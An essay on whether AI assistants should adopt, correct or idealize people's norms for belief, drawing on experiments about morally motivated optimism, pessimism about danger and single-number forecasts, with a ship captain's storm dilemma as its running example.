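# Whether AI should learn people's epistemic norms or correct them

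## Norms for belief and the standard theory of rational choice

An epistemic norm is a standard for how people ought to form, hold or revise their beliefs. Examples include "Believe what the evidence supports" and "Think the best of your friends", which can conflict when there is evidence that a friend has stolen something. An AI system that advises people, or acts for them, has to deal with both kinds of norm. It can adopt a person's norms, replace them with others, or try to work out which norms the person would still accept after reflection. The problem involves epistemology (the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief), the psychology of reasoning, and the design of AI systems.

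*Belief Utility as an Explanatory Virtue* (Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil, 2015) adapts an example from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A ship's captain in a storm must turn the wheel to port or to starboard. The evidence favours the hypothesis that port is right, but turning to port when starboard is right would be far worse than turning to starboard when port is right.

Suppose the captain turns to starboard. He may think that port is probably right but that acting on that belief would put the ship at too much risk. Or he may have come to believe that starboard is right because that is the safer thing to believe. Caution affects only his action in the first case but also his belief in the second, and a sailor watching from the deck couldn't tell the two cases apart. Johnson and colleagues call the first picture decision-theoretic and the second pragmatist.

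### Expected utility

The decision-theoretic picture needs a little vocabulary. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Evidence is whatever bears on whether a hypothesis is true; for the captain that means charts, soundings and the look of the water. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the credence that it will come about:

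EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is the act, s ranges over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the credence in s, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. This simple form of the formula assumes that the act doesn't affect which state is actual. The assumption is reasonable for the captain, because turning the wheel doesn't move the rocks. A decision-theoretically rational agent first forms credences from the evidence alone, then chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

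Some invented numbers make the captain's choice concrete. Let a wreck cost 100 units of utility and a needless detour cost 10.

| | Port is right | Starboard is right |
|---|---|---|
| Turn to port | 0 | −100 |
| Turn to starboard | −10 | 0 |

If the evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that port is right, turning to port has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−100) = −20, and turning to starboard has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−10) = −8. So the captain should turn to starboard, while continuing to think that port is probably right. With these stakes, he should turn to starboard whenever his credence that starboard is right is above 10/110, or about 0.09, which includes the case where he is 90 percent sure of port.

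The standard theory already allows for caution, so problems arise when people apply caution a second time. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of only 0.05 that starboard is right. Turning to port then has an expected utility of −5 and turning to starboard −9.5, so port is the better choice. But this captain's dread of a wreck raises his credence in starboard to 0.15. He now calculates −15 for port and −8.5 for starboard, and turns to starboard. Given his evidence, he has accepted an expected loss of 9.5 to avoid one of 5. Johnson and colleagues note more generally that people who adjust their beliefs for prudence, and then act prudently on the adjusted beliefs, adjust twice and may end up too conservative.

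### Why the stakes stay out of the credence

Avoiding double counting is one reason to keep the stakes out of a credence. A more basic reason is that how bad a shipwreck would be has no bearing on where the rocks are. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, reflects this. It sets the new credence in a hypothesis H, after evidence E, at P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Every term is a probability, and none represents how much anyone would mind if H were true.

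Other people may also use the credence. Suppose a second ship is following the first, and its hull is shallow enough to pass over the rocks unharmed, so the detour is the worse mistake for it. Its captain signals ahead to ask which way is likely to be right. If the first captain has shaded his credence to protect his own hull, it is bad advice for her, and she can't correct it unless she knows how much he shaded it. Both captains can use an unshaded credence, since each can combine it with their own utilities.

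Stakes still matter to thinking. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021), in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, list several places where philosophers agree that values belong: in choosing which questions to answer, in judging whether knowledge is worth the resources needed to get it, and in deciding how much effort and evidence a risky decision calls for. In their vaccine example, values may properly affect whether scientists pursue a vaccine and how much evidence they demand before anyone distributes it, but many scholars hold that values shouldn't affect whether the scientists believe it is safe. Some philosophers dissent, including defenders of moral encroachment, the view that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs to be justified.

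The separation of belief from value has wider support than the rest of the theory. Johnson and colleagues point out that most behavioural economists don't think people maximize utility. Yet most of the amended theories these economists have proposed still assume that a person's beliefs about the odds are fixed before the person starts choosing.

Peirce's own definition of belief is awkward for this argument. In an 1898 lecture, which Hookway's *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science* quotes, he defined full belief as "willingness to act upon the proposition in vital crises". A storm at sea is a vital crisis, so the definition, read literally, makes any captain who steers by the starboard hypothesis a believer in it, and the difference between the two captains disappears. Credences restore the difference because they allow willingness to act to depend on both how likely a hypothesis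 seems and how much is at stake. Peirce instead concluded that belief in his sense has no place in science, which merely adds propositions to its list of premises. This also separates inquiry from the pressure to act, though it puts the boundary in a different place.

### Clifford and James

The classic dispute over reasons for belief began in 1877, when the mathematician William Kingdon Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his ship is unsound but suppresses his doubts because repairs would be costly and slow. He sincerely comes to believe that the ship is safe, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thought the owner would be just as guilty if the ship arrived unharmed, because he had formed his belief by stifling doubts instead of investigating. He concluded that believing something without enough evidence for it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone". This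 rule is the best-known statement of evidentialism, the view that only evidence can justify a belief. The American philosopher William James replied in 1896 that people sometimes may, and sometimes must, believe without sufficient evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) sets out his conditions: both competing hypotheses must be live possibilities for the person, the evidence must not be compelling either way, the issue must be momentous, and declining to choose must amount to a choice. In other cases, James was content to follow the evidence.

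Clifford's rule forbids both the shipowner's shift towards a comforting belief and the pragmatist captain's shift towards an alarming one. It is less clear whether James would permit the captain's belief. The captain's choice is certainly forced and momentous, but his evidence favours port, and James would excuse him only if that evidence were too weak to settle the question.

James's best cases are those where "faith in a fact can help create the fact". For example, a patient may have read that people who firmly expect to survive cancer are more likely to survive it. Believing in recovery is then prudent, even though neither the patient nor the doctors have sufficient evidence for it. The simple formula above doesn't apply here, because the belief changes the odds. An evidentialist can reasonably answer that if the patient knows confidence helps, that knowledge is itself evidence of a better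 chance. But this answer justifies only as much confidence as the real effect supports.

Other cases are harder to accommodate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who smells something suspicious at home, whose teenage son says it is incense, and who knows that coming to see him as a habitual drug user would badly damage their relationship. It is prudent for this parent to suspend judgement, or even to believe the incense story. For a parent with the same evidence who regards occasional drug use as harmless fun, it may be prudent to believe that the son has taken it up. Prudential norms, which rest on what is good for the believer, can therefore require different beliefs of two people with identical evidence. So can moral norms, which rest on what someone owes to others. Strict evidentialism doesn't allow this, which matters a good deal for a machine that serves both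 households.

### A bias and a norm

The captain's inflated fear could be a bias or a norm. It is a bias if it departs from his own standards and he disowns it once he sees it. For example, someone might point out that his estimate of the danger is higher than the chart supports, and he might be embarrassed and lower it. But he might instead reply that he knows what the chart supports, and that a captain in a storm ought to assume the worst. Then his fear reflects a norm he endorses, and he disagrees with the standard theory about how to believe.

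Psychologists have mostly assumed the first case. On the traditional account that Cusimano and Lombrozo describe, ordinary people share the scientist's commitment to evidence and impartiality, and fall short of it through processes they aren't aware of: they look for evidence in lopsided ways, or set a harder test for unwelcome claims than for welcome ones. The two psychologists argue that this account is often wrong, and point to experiments in which people say outright that someone should, for example, presume a friend innocent against the evidence. (They use "biased" for any belief that departs from evidentialism or impartiality, whether or not the believer approves. It is clearer to keep "bias" for the departures that a person would disown.)

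Helping someone means different things depending on whether their belief comes from a bias or from a norm they endorse. Someone with a bias has fallen short of their own standard and will probably be grateful for the correction. But someone following a norm they endorse has made no such mistake, so whoever changes the belief is replacing one standard with another and should explain why the new one is better. Cusimano and Lombrozo suspect that overlooking this difference has made teaching less effective. Lessons in good reasoning rarely carry over beyond the setting in which people learn them, and one explanation is that learners don't accept the standard outside that setting. The evidence for this is suggestive at most, since general skills are hard to transfer anyway, as Cusimano and Lombrozo acknowledge.

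Endorsing a norm doesn't make it a good one. A ship's captain may believe in assuming the worst only because he has never noticed that the expected utility calculation already accounts for how bad a wreck would be. If someone showed him this, he might drop the rule, or he might keep it because he thinks nobody does such calculations in a real storm.

### Where an AI system could apply a norm

Norms for belief apply to a machine only if it has something like beliefs. Ma and Valton (2023) argue in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* that machines can have them. They take a belief to be a state whose role is, roughly, to dispose its holder to reason and act as though some proposition were true. They allow AI beliefs to take the form of credences, such as a medical system's output that a patient has a 75 percent chance of having some condition. Ma and Valton think little would be lost if readers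 who object to the word "belief" used "belief-like states" instead.

A norm can then apply to such a system's estimate (its own credence), its report (what it tells the person), and its action (what it does on the person's behalf). Suppose a user shares a bank account with a friend, and money has gone missing. The user firmly believes that one should think the best of one's friends, and asks an assistant to go through the records and draft a message. The records support a credence of 0.7 that the friend took the money.

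Applying the user's norm to the action is fairly easy to defend. The assistant drafts a friendly question instead of an accusation, and the standard theory allows this because a false accusation could end a friendship, a harm that counts among the utilities. Applying the norm to the report is more delicate. The assistant could give the figure plainly, give it along with the innocent explanations, or say that the friend probably didn't do it, which would contradict its own estimate. Applying the norm to the estimate itself avoids that contradiction, since the assistant would report, say, 0.4 and have a credence of 0.4. But this raises the same problem as the second ship did, because the lowered figure would then affect the assistant's other conclusions, such as whether to flag the next withdrawal, and the user could no longer ask for the unadjusted number.

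People's intuitions also divide at these boundaries. Ma and Valton discuss COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. It gave an 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose only prior offences were four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies. One of the two finds it very intuitive that the score wronged Borden merely by being the algorithm's belief about her. The other doesn't find this intuitive if nobody ever learns of the score or acts on it.

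There are three broad answers to what a system should do with a norm that departs from the standard theory, and the captain can stand in for any user. A system that learns the norm adopts his rule of assuming the worst and tells him that starboard is right. One that corrects the norm bases its credence on the evidence, reports that port is probably right, and recommends starboard anyway because of the harm a wreck would do. The third answer is to idealize, replacing the captain's actual views with those he would hold under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more time. A system can also mix these approaches, for instance by correcting the estimate but steering by the captain's own rule. Idealizing is the hardest of the three because the system has to predict whether the captain would keep his rule after seeing the arithmetic, a question he may never have considered.

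## What people say others ought to believe

An AI system that serves people needs to know which epistemic norms they hold. One way to find out is to describe a situation to ordinary people and ask what the person in it ought to believe. Their answers are lay epistemic prescriptions. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) collected such answers in three experiments. Psychologists already knew that people engage in motivated reasoning, in which the desirability or usefulness of a conclusion affects whether someone believes it. The experiments tested whether people also recommend motivated reasoning to others.

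### A friend, a spouse and an impartial machine

In one of their stories, Adam's childhood friend John is in trouble at college because the campus police have found a small bag of cocaine in his room. John insists that it isn't his and asks Adam, as a close friend, to believe him. Adam then learns that John has no roommate, that people have seen him around known drug dealers, and that he has been missing classes.

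In the first experiment, 839 American adults each read one of six stories like this. They predicted what Adam would actually believe, then estimated the probability of innocence that an advanced, perfectly detached AI would arrive at if it had scanned his brain and knew everything he knew about John. They also marked the most optimistic and most pessimistic figures that the evidence allowed, once for the AI and once for Adam. Finally, they used a slider to indicate what Adam ought to believe. The slider started at the figure they had just called the best estimate, so anyone who moved it was knowingly departing from accuracy.

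On average, people put the accurate figure at 31 out of 100 and the right belief at 41, where a higher number means more confidence in the morally favoured belief. If they thought that only evidence should affect belief, the two figures would have been the same. 53 percent prescribed a belief more optimistic than the one they considered accurate, and 17 percent prescribed a figure outside the range they had said the character's evidence allowed. The gap varied a good deal between stories.

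| Morally favoured belief | Evidence against it | Most accurate | Ought to believe | Went beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newlywed's marriage will last | 70% of similar couples divorce | 49 | 68 | 33% |
| A husband will survive cancer | Only 15% of patients live past a year | 24 | 36 | 23% |
| An approaching Black man is not dangerous | 80% of young Black men in the story's neighbourhood are in a dangerous gang | 30 | 39 | 14% |
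| A new pupil will behave tomorrow | He and his older siblings have behaved badly | 17 | 25 | 13% |
| A friend is innocent | Cocaine in his room, rumours about dealers | 39 | 44 | 9% |
| An approaching woman is the surgeon, not a nurse | 90% of surgeons at the practice are men | 30 | 31 | 8% |

The one-point difference in the surgeon story is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest that the moral norm there, against judging a woman by statistics about her sex, was too weak to compete with accuracy. Their ratings don't fit this explanation well, because participants agreed with that norm about as strongly as with the one against prejudging a pupil (4.90 and 4.91 on a seven-point scale), and more strongly than with the one about giving friends the benefit of the doubt (4.35). Across all the stories, though, participants who agreed more strongly with the relevant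 norm prescribed larger departures from accuracy.

An average of 41 is much closer to the evidence than to full confidence in the hopeful belief, and 47 percent of participants prescribed no extra optimism. A designer who treats these results as "the human norm" would be averaging over people who disagree about whether morality should affect belief.

Participants predicted that the newlywed and the teacher would follow the evidence, but said that both ought to be more hopeful than the evidence supported. A system that only observed what newlyweds believe would therefore miss what other people think newlyweds should believe.

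Participants also set different standards for Adam and the machine. Averaged over the six stories, the most optimistic figure that the evidence allowed was 54 for the human character and 50 for the machine, although both had the same information. The machine was included only as a benchmark. Participants were asked what it would estimate, and the instructions had already described it as detached, so the result doesn't show that people want machines to be impartial.

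The difference suggests that participants thought Adam had a duty to think well of John because he is John's friend. An assistant that works for Adam isn't John's friend. If its designers set its estimate of John's innocence at 44 because people say Adam ought to believe 44, they would be relying on an answer about what a friend ought to believe, not what the assistant ought to believe.

### Two routes from morality to belief

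Cusimano and Lombrozo tested two ways in which a moral reason could lead someone to prescribe a belief that the evidence doesn't favour. First, the moral reason could lower the amount of evidence the belief requires. As John's loyal friend, Adam would need a lot of evidence to think badly of him but only a little to think well of him. Adam could then believe that John is innocent and still sincerely say that he believes things only on sufficient evidence. Second, the moral reason could be a separate justification for the belief, one that can outweigh the evidence. Adam might then admit that his evidence is insufficient but say that he owes John the belief anyway.

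The extra latitude that participants gave the human characters supports the threshold route. The difference was small (four points) and appeared reliably only in the stories about cancer, marriage and friendship. But it was all on the optimistic side, since the most pessimistic figure that the evidence allowed was 19 for both the characters and the machine. This counts against a more innocent explanation, that Adam has to be more careful than a machine because he has more at stake. Extra care would have widened the range at both ends.

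The 17 percent who went beyond their own stated limits are evidence for the separate justification, because they had marked those limits a moment earlier and so knew they were exceeding them. The two routes also seem to matter to different degrees in different relationships. Among participants who prescribed extra optimism, half went beyond the evidence in the marriage story and 44 percent in the cancer story, but only 15 percent did so for Adam.

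A system that works with credences could accommodate a lower threshold for belief fairly easily, because a credence doesn't depend on the threshold. Two people can agree that the probability of John's innocence is 0.39 and disagree about whether that is enough to believe him. An assistant could therefore keep its estimate at 0.39 and use Adam's threshold when deciding whether to treat the matter as settled. A separate moral justification is harder to accommodate because it would require a different estimate. Participants did raise the probability itself, so unless they were using the slider loosely, a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation.

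### Two believers with the same evidence

The second experiment replaced the machine with another person. Adam tells everything he has learned to Jasmine, who also grew up with John but has lost touch with him. Jasmine has no obligations to John, but the thought of anyone getting involved in drugs upsets her. Some of the 1,021 participants read that both decide John is innocent, Adam out of loyalty and Jasmine because she prefers to think so. The others read that both set these feelings aside and decide he is guilty. The stories about the pupil, the cancer patient and the newlywed had matching pairs of characters.

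Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how justified and permissible each belief was. Averaged over the four stories, an optimistic belief scored 5.02 when it came from a moral duty and 4.34 when it came from a preference. When both characters followed the evidence instead, the one who had set aside a duty scored lower (5.04) than the one who had set aside a preference (5.30). Participants also thought the dutiful optimist had better evidence than the wishful one (3.87 against 3.37), though the two had shared everything they knew. If the optimistic belief turned out to be true, participants were more willing to say that the dutiful optimist had known it.

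These averages combine stories with different results, and the difference matters for the norm about friends. The figures below are for the character with the moral duty.

| Story | Follows the evidence | Believes the best |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 5.76 | 4.41 |
| Friend | 5.27 | 4.76 |
| Cancer | 5.50 | 5.45 |
| Marriage | 3.65 | 5.53 |

The marriage story was the only one in which participants thought the character was clearly more justified in believing the best. In the friendship story, they thought Adam was somewhat more justified in concluding that John was guilty. The friendship results are therefore better evidence that people are lenient towards biased beliefs about friends than that they think friends have a duty to hold them.

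Cusimano and Lombrozo recognized a weakness in the marriage story, which is that a husband's optimism could rest on things he knows about his marriage but can't put into words. For the third experiment, they rewrote the story so that Brian, the 19-year-old newlywed, tells his friend Patrick everything, including his gut feelings. They then asked participants for the accurate chance of divorce given Brian's information and, separately, given Patrick's. The worry was partly right, since participants put the chance a few points lower given Brian's information. Cusimano and Lombrozo excluded everyone whose two estimates differed by more than ten points, which left 142 of 233 people.

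The effect persisted among these participants. They put the accurate chance of divorce at nearly 60 percent, yet they rated Brian as more justified in believing there was no chance (5.24) than in believing there was a 70 percent chance (4.05).

Patrick's scores are puzzling, however. He has no duty to be optimistic, and zero is much further from 60 than 70 is, but participants rated him about equally justified in either belief (4.74 and 4.62). Perhaps some took "no chance" as a friendly expression of confidence in the couple rather than as a probability. If so, the same interpretation may explain part of Brian's score.

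The third experiment also hints at why people think Brian has a duty to be optimistic. Participants rated his obligation to believe the best of his marriage at 4.32 and Patrick's at 2.15. The difference was larger among those who thought pessimism would make it especially hard for Brian to act like an optimistic husband. Participants also rated how wrong it would be for Brian to be secretly pessimistic but act in every respect as if he were optimistic. Their average rating was 3.15, below the middle of the scale. So a good part of the duty seems to concern how Brian treats his marriage. People may need a hopeful belief to act hopefully, but an AI assistant can warmly help Brian plan an anniversary whatever its estimate of the divorce rate.

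None of this shows whether people ever prescribe pessimism, because in all six stories the moral reason favours the more hopeful belief. Cusimano and Lombrozo describe, but didn't test, a case that could go the other way. If a friend is accused of sexual assault, duties to the alleged victim may require strict objectivity, or even giving more weight to the accuser's word than to the friend's. The ship's captain differs even more from these stories, because his reason for assuming the worst is prudence, not loyalty or respect.

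### How people judge their own beliefs

It is easy to recommend optimism to a character in a story, and people might hold themselves to a stricter standard. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) therefore asked participants about their own beliefs. In the first two studies, 347 people considered claims such as "God exists", "people have free will" and "genetically modified foods are safe to eat". For each claim, they reported whether they believed it, whether their evidence supported or opposed it, and whether believing it would make them, for instance, a better friend or more useful to society.

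Participants mostly followed their evidence, believing 90 percent of the claims they thought it favoured and 17 percent of the others. But for claims in the top fifth for moral value, they believed 43 percent of those that their evidence did not favour, and on the whole felt justified in doing so. Practical benefits, such as an easier life, made no difference once the analysis took moral value into account.

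The 43 percent includes cases where people thought the evidence was evenly balanced, and doesn't separate them from cases where people believed against their evidence. Someone who finds the arguments about free will balanced, and believes in it because it makes her a better person, is doing something close to what James permitted. Her belief would be harder to defend if her evidence were against it.

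Further studies created the bias in the laboratory. In the 1990s, two groups of researchers surveyed restaurant customers in Houston by very similar methods. One group reported that ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers, and the other found no difference. Cusimano and Lombrozo had 1,070 people read about one of these surveys, and told only half of them the results. People who learned that the survey had found a racial difference rated its quality lower than people who knew only its methods and aims (3.49 against 3.84 out of seven). Learning the result of the other survey had almost no effect on its rating.

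Participants who had read about the racial difference were also more likely to say that their view of what is disrespectful had influenced their assessment. This is unusual because people normally see more bias in others than in themselves, a pattern known as the bias blind spot. In a follow-up with 700 people, those who declined to accept the racial difference reported about as much influence on themselves as on other participants.

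Most people said that their concern about respect had influenced them by the right amount (74 percent in the first tipping study and 60 percent in the follow-up). These figures include people who reported hardly any influence, so they don't show what share of biased people approve of their bias. But approval was no lower in the groups that reported the most influence, which is better evidence. If a bias is a departure from the evidence that people disown once they notice it, many of these departures look more like norms than biases.

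### Support for evidence in general

Surveys seem to point the other way. *Moralized Rationality* (Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka, 2016) measured attitudes to logic and evidence in eight studies. Cusimano and Lombrozo cite its finding that 78 percent of participants agreed with statements that it was personally important to them to be able to justify their beliefs with argument and evidence. If those participants resembled the ones who read about Adam and Brian, at least 31 percent of people would both agree with such statements and prescribe more optimism than the evidence supports.

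That isn't necessarily inconsistent. A person can value evidence and make an exception for a spouse, just as someone who values honesty may keep quiet about a surprise party. The survey statements are also about the respondent's own beliefs. Ståhl and colleagues distinguish caring about being rational from regarding rationality as a moral virtue that everyone ought to have. Someone with the second attitude would agree that it is morally good to doubt anything that lacks supporting evidence, to paraphrase an item reproduced in *Moralisation of Rationality*. When 283 people responded to 44 statements of both kinds, the two attitudes correlated at only 0.30. So the 78 percent who want good reasons for their own beliefs may include many who wouldn't blame Brian for lacking them.

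People's general attitudes to evidence correlate with what they believe. Cusimano and Lombrozo cite work by Pennycook and colleagues on people who think everyone should reason with active open-mindedness, which involves considering evidence against one's own beliefs and changing one's mind when that evidence is good. These people tend to hold more scientific and fewer superstitious beliefs. According to Cusimano and Lombrozo's 2021 review, people with such attitudes also make more accurate predictions about matters from basketball games to world events. These correlations don't show that persuading someone to adopt the norm would make that person more accurate.

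People also don't always follow the norm they profess. Antoine Marie, in *Moralizing rationality*, describes a study with Michael Bang Petersen in which people who regarded reliance on evidence and logic as a moral virtue shared more hostile and false news about their political rivals. *The amoral atheist* reports that this moral attitude is more common among people with weaker religious belief, so an AI system that held every user to it would favour some groups' norms over others'.

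### Forecasts that are likely to be right

Even someone who forms credences from evidence alone must sometimes reduce them to a single number, and ordinary people's preferences about how to do this also differ from a common expert standard. Suppose a garage's last ten repairs took 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 days, and a customer wants a single-number forecast for the next one. If the future resembles the past, the main candidates compare as follows.

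| Forecast | Chance of being exactly right | Average error in days | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (the mode, or most common value) | 40% | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| 2 days (the median, or middle value) | 20% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 3 days (the mean) | 10% | 2.0 | 7.2 |

Which forecast is best depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one. In general, the best forecast is the one with the lowest expected penalty:

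Σ p(e) × P(e)

Here e is the size of an error, p(e) is the probability of making it, and P(e) is the penalty for it. Many statistical models use the squared error, P(e) = e², which penalizes large errors heavily and makes the mean the best forecast. If each extra day of error adds the same penalty, so that P(e) = e, the median is best. If each extra day adds less than the one before, as with P(e) = √e, the expected penalties for forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 days are about 1.01, 1.10 and 1.27, so the best answer to give the customer is "1 day".

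Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found in 16 studies that laypeople typically have this last kind of preference. In one study, participants saw how many spotted petals each of 35 five-petalled flowers had. The mean was 3.2, the median 4 and the mode 5. When they predicted the number for the next flower, 68 percent answered within half a petal of the mode. Confusion doesn't seem to be the reason, because in two similar studies people who were better with numbers were more likely to choose the mode.

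Even when it cost them money, people preferred a model that was exactly right more often to one that minimized squared error. Dietvorst showed participants the past predictions of two such models, asked them to choose one to make a further prediction, and paid them more the smaller that prediction's squared error was. The model that was exactly right more often also made some large mistakes, and 87 percent chose it although choosing it paid less on average.

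People don't always prefer the model that is exactly right more often, though. In another study, one model was always off by one, while the other was exactly right in two cases out of ten and off by four or eight in the rest. The model that was always off by one was preferred by 92 percent of participants. So people seem to want a good chance of a near-perfect prediction, and beyond a certain point they care less about how large a miss is.

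This preference is much easier to reconcile with the standard theory than Adam's or Brian's optimism, because the penalty is a kind of utility and affects only which number the forecaster reports. The customer at the garage can have a credence of 0.4 in a one-day repair, and accurate credences in all the longer ones, and still want to hear "1 day". Acting on that number alone would be a mistake, for example by hiring a replacement car for one day when half of the past repairs took two to five days and one took ten. An assistant could give the customer the forecast she prefers and use the whole distribution when it books the car.

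The same preference can make people look biased when they aren't. Dietvorst discusses a 1978 study in which students predicted that they would live ten years longer than average, which the researcher took as a self-serving belief. But ages at death are skewed. In the United States in 2015, the mean was 78.9 and the most common age was 87. The students may have been naming the most likely age. If so, an attempt to correct their optimism would have targeted a belief they didn't hold.

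## Pessimism as a rule for belief

Psychologists have studied whether people, like the storm captain, lean towards believing there is danger when mistakes would have serious consequences. They have done much less research on whether people think they should lean that way.

### Dire and innocuous explanations

Johnson and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which of the two captains people resemble. In each, they asked separately what people would do and what they believed. Two hundred people took part in the first, and the analysis covers the 168 who passed the checks. Participants read about pairs of rare diseases that were equally common. In one pair, both diseases caused itchy skin and spots on the face, but one also caused mild soreness and the other a potentially fatal tumour. The medicines for the two diseases in each pair worked equally often and had no side effects.

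One patient had the soreness, another had the tumour, and a third had one of these two symptoms, but nobody knew which. Participants said which disease they would treat if they could treat only one, and which disease they thought the patient had. Johnson and colleagues put the answers on a scale from −5 (definitely the minor disease) to 5 (definitely the severe one).

For the third patient, participants strongly favoured treating the severe disease, which is sensible on either account of the captain. But the evidence fitted both diseases equally well, so someone who keeps the stakes out of their credences should have answered zero to the belief question.

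| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 168 | 168 | 90 |
| Action when the evidence is ambiguous | 2.72 | 3.10 | 2.97 |
| Belief when the evidence is ambiguous | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Strength of belief in the dire explanation when the evidence favours it | 3.91 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Strength of belief in the innocuous explanation when the evidence favours it | 3.25 | 3.68 (difference not significant) | 2.28 |

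The average belief in the first experiment was 0.14, and Johnson and colleagues calculated that the data were 5.6 times more likely if there was no shift than if there was one. Participants did show a different asymmetry. They were surer of the severe disease when the patient had the tumour than of the minor disease when the patient had the soreness, although the two symptoms were equally informative.

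The second experiment replaced the patients with six other situations. In one, an airport screener knows that half of all triangular bags are dangerous. The X-ray machine gives a check mark for a safe bag and an X for a dangerous one, but the screener can't tell which mark has appeared. Beliefs did lean towards danger, by 0.50, when the evidence was ambiguous, but the asymmetry between the clear cases disappeared. The third experiment made the evidence less clear by adding a sign, such as a brown dot, that nobody could check. Both effects appeared, though the statistical support for the asymmetry was weak.

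So each effect appeared in two of the three experiments, but not the same two. The lean was also small. If we read the scale as a probability, 0.50 corresponds to a credence of 55 percent instead of 50, while the answers about action shifted about six times as much.

Johnson and colleagues consider whether participants misread the belief question as asking which disease they would act as though the patient had. They think this unlikely, because the question about action was on the same page and the order of the questions made no difference. But a participant who thought the two explanations equally likely, and felt she should choose one, had a good reason to choose the one that would do less harm if it were wrong.

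Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, found that people judged a controllable event likelier when it was very bad than when it was more neutral, even with an unambiguous display of the probability in front of them. They explain that if underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, someone who has to name a single number has reason to err on the high side. Dietvorst's forecasters similarly had reason to name the mode. Harris, Corner and Hahn conclude that the badness of an event doesn't intrinsically bias people's probability estimates.

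The tendency to overestimate danger also appears in other research. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) ran five studies looking for the well-known tendency to think that bad things happen mostly to other people. After controlling for statistical artefacts, they found no sign of it, and in two studies people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

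All these experiments measure people's beliefs, not the norms they endorse. Nobody asked the participants what the screener ought to believe about the bag.

### Whether people endorse it

Professional weather forecasters seem to overstate the likelihood of severe impacts, even though they don't approve of doing so. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, gave 213 weather professionals from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam the numerical probability of an impact such as flooding. The forecasters then issued a warning by ticking a cell in a grid with rows for likelihood and columns for severity. Since severity had its own columns, they didn't need to exaggerate the likelihood to convey how bad the impact would be.

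Many forecasters still gave higher likelihood ratings overall to severe impacts than to minor ones with the same probabilities. Their share ranged from 47 percent in the Philippines to 79 percent in Vietnam, though the average difference was reliable only in Vietnam and Indonesia. But when the forecasters saw the two strategies side by side, only 17 to 32 percent in each country chose the one that raises the likelihood with the severity. The strategy they said they used was also unrelated to how they had just rated the impacts. Liefgreen and colleagues describe these last questions as an extra for which they hadn't optimized the materials, and the grid measures what forecasters report, not what they privately think. Still, the forecasters' rejection of the strategy suggests that their higher ratings for severe impacts reflect a bias rather than a norm they hold.

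Laypeople gave a different answer in five studies that Miller, Strueder and colleagues (2024) ran at the start of the COVID pandemic, reported in *Do people desire optimism from others during a novel global crisis?* Participants judged whether various people should be optimistic, realistic or pessimistic when estimating how likely something was. They generally wanted others to have a pessimistic bias about bad outcomes that worried them a great deal, but favoured more accurate estimates for good outcomes. They often justified the pessimism by saying it would get people to protect themselves.

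*Lay Attitudes about Optimism in the Face of a Pandemic*, a poster by Miller, Park and Windschitl (2020), gives more detail on what appear to be the same five studies. In April 2020, 584 participants answered questions about outcomes that included catching COVID, a shortage of respirators and a vaccine within twelve months. In one study of 102 people, participants thought that everyone should be pessimistic but that only they themselves already were. In another, participants prescribed pessimism about catching flu in an ordinary season, though less of it. Miller, Park and Windschitl concluded that participants thought people should underestimate the chance of good outcomes as well as overestimate the chance of bad ones. The published article doesn't repeat this conclusion, so the evidence that people prescribe pessimism is stronger for feared outcomes than for hoped-for ones.

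The pandemic may have affected the answers people gave in April 2020. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compared 58 people tested outside the pandemic with 65 tested during it, and found that the second group showed less of the usual optimistic bias when revising their own estimates of personal risk. But the prescriptions weren't only a reaction to an immediate threat, since Miller (2023), in *The optimism gap*, found that people also recommend pessimistic estimates of sea-level rise.

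Miller also found that the wording of the question strongly affects how much optimism people seem to recommend. Her participants generally didn't want others to overestimate how likely desirable events were. Someone can want a friend to feel hopeful without wanting her to get the odds wrong. But wording can't fully explain the contrast with Cusimano and Lombrozo's results, because their participants gave a number on a slider and still prescribed optimism. A more likely explanation is that loyalty to a spouse gives people a reason to hope, while an epidemic gives them a reason to fear.

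The two norms also differ in whom they apply to. Brian had a duty to be optimistic about his marriage that his friend Patrick mostly didn't share, but Miller and colleagues' participants prescribed pessimism for themselves, relatives and public officials. A norm that covers everyone is a better candidate for an AI assistant than one that depends on a role such as husband. However, pessimism is usually justified because it gets people to take precautions, and an assistant can take precautions, such as ordering groceries for delivery, whatever its estimate of the risk.

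### Precaution, motivation and disappointment

People who expect the worst may be trying to avoid a harm, to make themselves work, or to make a bad outcome easier to bear. An assistant would need to respond differently to each aim.

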